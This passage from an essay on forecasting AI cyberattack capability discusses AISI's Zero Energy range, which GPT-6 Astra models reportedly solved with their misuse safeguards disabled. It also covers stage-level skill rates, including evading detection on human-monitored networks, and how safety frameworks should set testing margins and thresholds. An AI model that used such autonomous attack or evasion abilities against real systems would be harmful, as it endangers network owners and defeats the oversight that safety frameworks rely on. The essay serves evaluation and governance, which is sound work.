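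The AI Security Institute says this evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. A doubling time describes how the average changes. To predict from it when models could carry out a particular attack, a forecaster would also need to know that the attack is as hard for models as its human completion time suggests.

### A range that fell at the first attempt

AISI then built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no route to the target left open on purpose. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6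 Sol, had failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse for the tests.

This looks much more like a sudden onset than the results on The Last Ones do, and it is a clear forecasting failure. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI had forecast, even though the institute kept revising its forecasts upwards.

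But the results don't prove that the underlying change was abrupt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure problem cut one run short. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%. If Sol's failures also came from 12 attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%. A rise from 22% to 78% between model generations would be large but not especially sudden.

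Mathur also reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models still had no login details, but the test they solved was probably easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about.

A jump from no successes to all successes could come from smaller improvements on individual skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short tasks that each test one skill. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If an attack had 20 stages and a model passed each one independently 85% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 4% of the time, compared with every time at 100% per stage. Irregular's averages come from its own tasks, not the stages of Zero Energy, so this calculation shows only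 that modest gains at each stage could be enough to produce such a jump.

Success barely changed on a third group of tasks, which test evading detection, going from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy had automated defences but no human security team. On a network monitored by people, evasion might be the stage that keeps full success rare, so a model that improved only at evasion could seem to improve suddenly overall.

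The Astra models also formed their own hypotheses about the network and ran experiments to check them, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that this is partly why AISI regards the results as a floor rather than a ceiling. If Sol failed because it couldn't experiment in this way, other tasks that require the same ability may have become solvable at the same time. Sol's failed runs would help to test this. If they show Sol experimenting in the same way but less reliably, that would suggest gradual improvement, while a missing prerequisite would be more likely if Sol never did so.

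Success rates no longer separate the two Astra models on this test, but a successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Cost per success is a continuous score that keeps improving after the success rate reaches 100%. However, forecasters can't calculate it before the first success, when they most need a continuous score.

### When to test, and how much margin to keep

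A safety framework is a published plan in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The plan can require repeated tests, a margin of safety, or a forecast. How well each requirement works depends on whether the capability appears suddenly or gradually.

Repeated testing is useful in every case, but how often to test depends on the transition width. For a task with a width of 2, testing at every doubling of compute gives as much warning as testing at every tenfold increase does for a task with a width of 10. If the onset is narrower than any practical testing interval, repeated tests give no advance warning, but they still limit how long a developer can have a dangerous model without knowing it. If onset is partly random, each new training run needs new tests, even if it is the same size as an earlier one.

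AISI noted, based on two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, that later versions of the same model can also bring notable jumps in capability. A developer may use a model internally before releasing it, so testing only at release could leave employees working with capabilities that nobody has tested.

A margin of safety, which means acting before the model reaches the dangerous level, works well when success rates rise gradually with compute. Suppose a developer will accept a success rate of up to 10% on some task and plans to increase compute tenfold. With a transition width of 100, the developer should stop if the current model succeeds more than 1.2% of the time, and about 250 attempts without a success would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the model is below that limit. With a width of 10, the limit falls to 0.14% and the test needs about 2,200 attempts. With a width of 3, the limit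 is about one success in 90,000, and checking it would take 270,000 attempts, or about $23 million at $85 each.

When a transition is narrow, a margin based on the success rate of the full task is impractical. Margins on the separate stages may still work if the stages improve gradually. If they don't, the developer needs precautions that don't depend on predicting the ability, such as restricting access to every new model until the tests are complete.

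The form of a required forecast should depend on how the capability appears. For a gradual task, the forecast can be a success rate with a range of error. For abrupt tasks with scattered onsets, it should give the number of tasks models are likely to become able to solve and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous. If chance determines which training runs learn the ability, the forecast should give the probability of learning it separately from how well a model performs once it has learned it. A single predicted date hides these differences, and a rule that requires one would encourage false precision.

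OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as Critical, the highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Finding flaws in many systems is closer to an aggregate score. Evaluators can count the systems where each model succeeds and track that count across models, so a margin and a forecast both make sense. Carrying out one complete new attack is closer to a single benchmark item. The count could rise steadily without giving any warning of the first complete attack, so this part of the threshold calls for frequent tests of both the whole task and its stages.

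The word "hardened", which OpenAI uses for both kinds of target, also needs a definition that evaluators can test. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, and AISI's results on Zero Energy support that rating. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Whether a model has reached the Critical threshold can therefore depend on how well defended the test targets are.

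OpenAI says it wrote its framework in 2023, well before models approached Critical, to help it identify progress and plan its response. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. An intermediate level like High gives time to prepare if models usually spend a while there before reaching Critical. But if the capability appears suddenly, a model could skip High in a single generation, so the response to Critical has to be ready before any model reaches High.

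The amount of computation allowed in a test also affects margins. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of compute budgets, which shows what both well-funded attackers and those with less money could do. A developer that tests at one modest budget may think it has a margin that an attacker could in fact remove by spending more.

Once a closed model can do something dangerous, defenders can estimate how long a model with freely downloadable weights will take to match it, regardless of how the closed model acquired the ability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. These lags give defenders a rough deadline, even for an ability nobody foresaw.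 But AISI cautions that the measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag averaged over many tasks may also be a poor guide to any one task.
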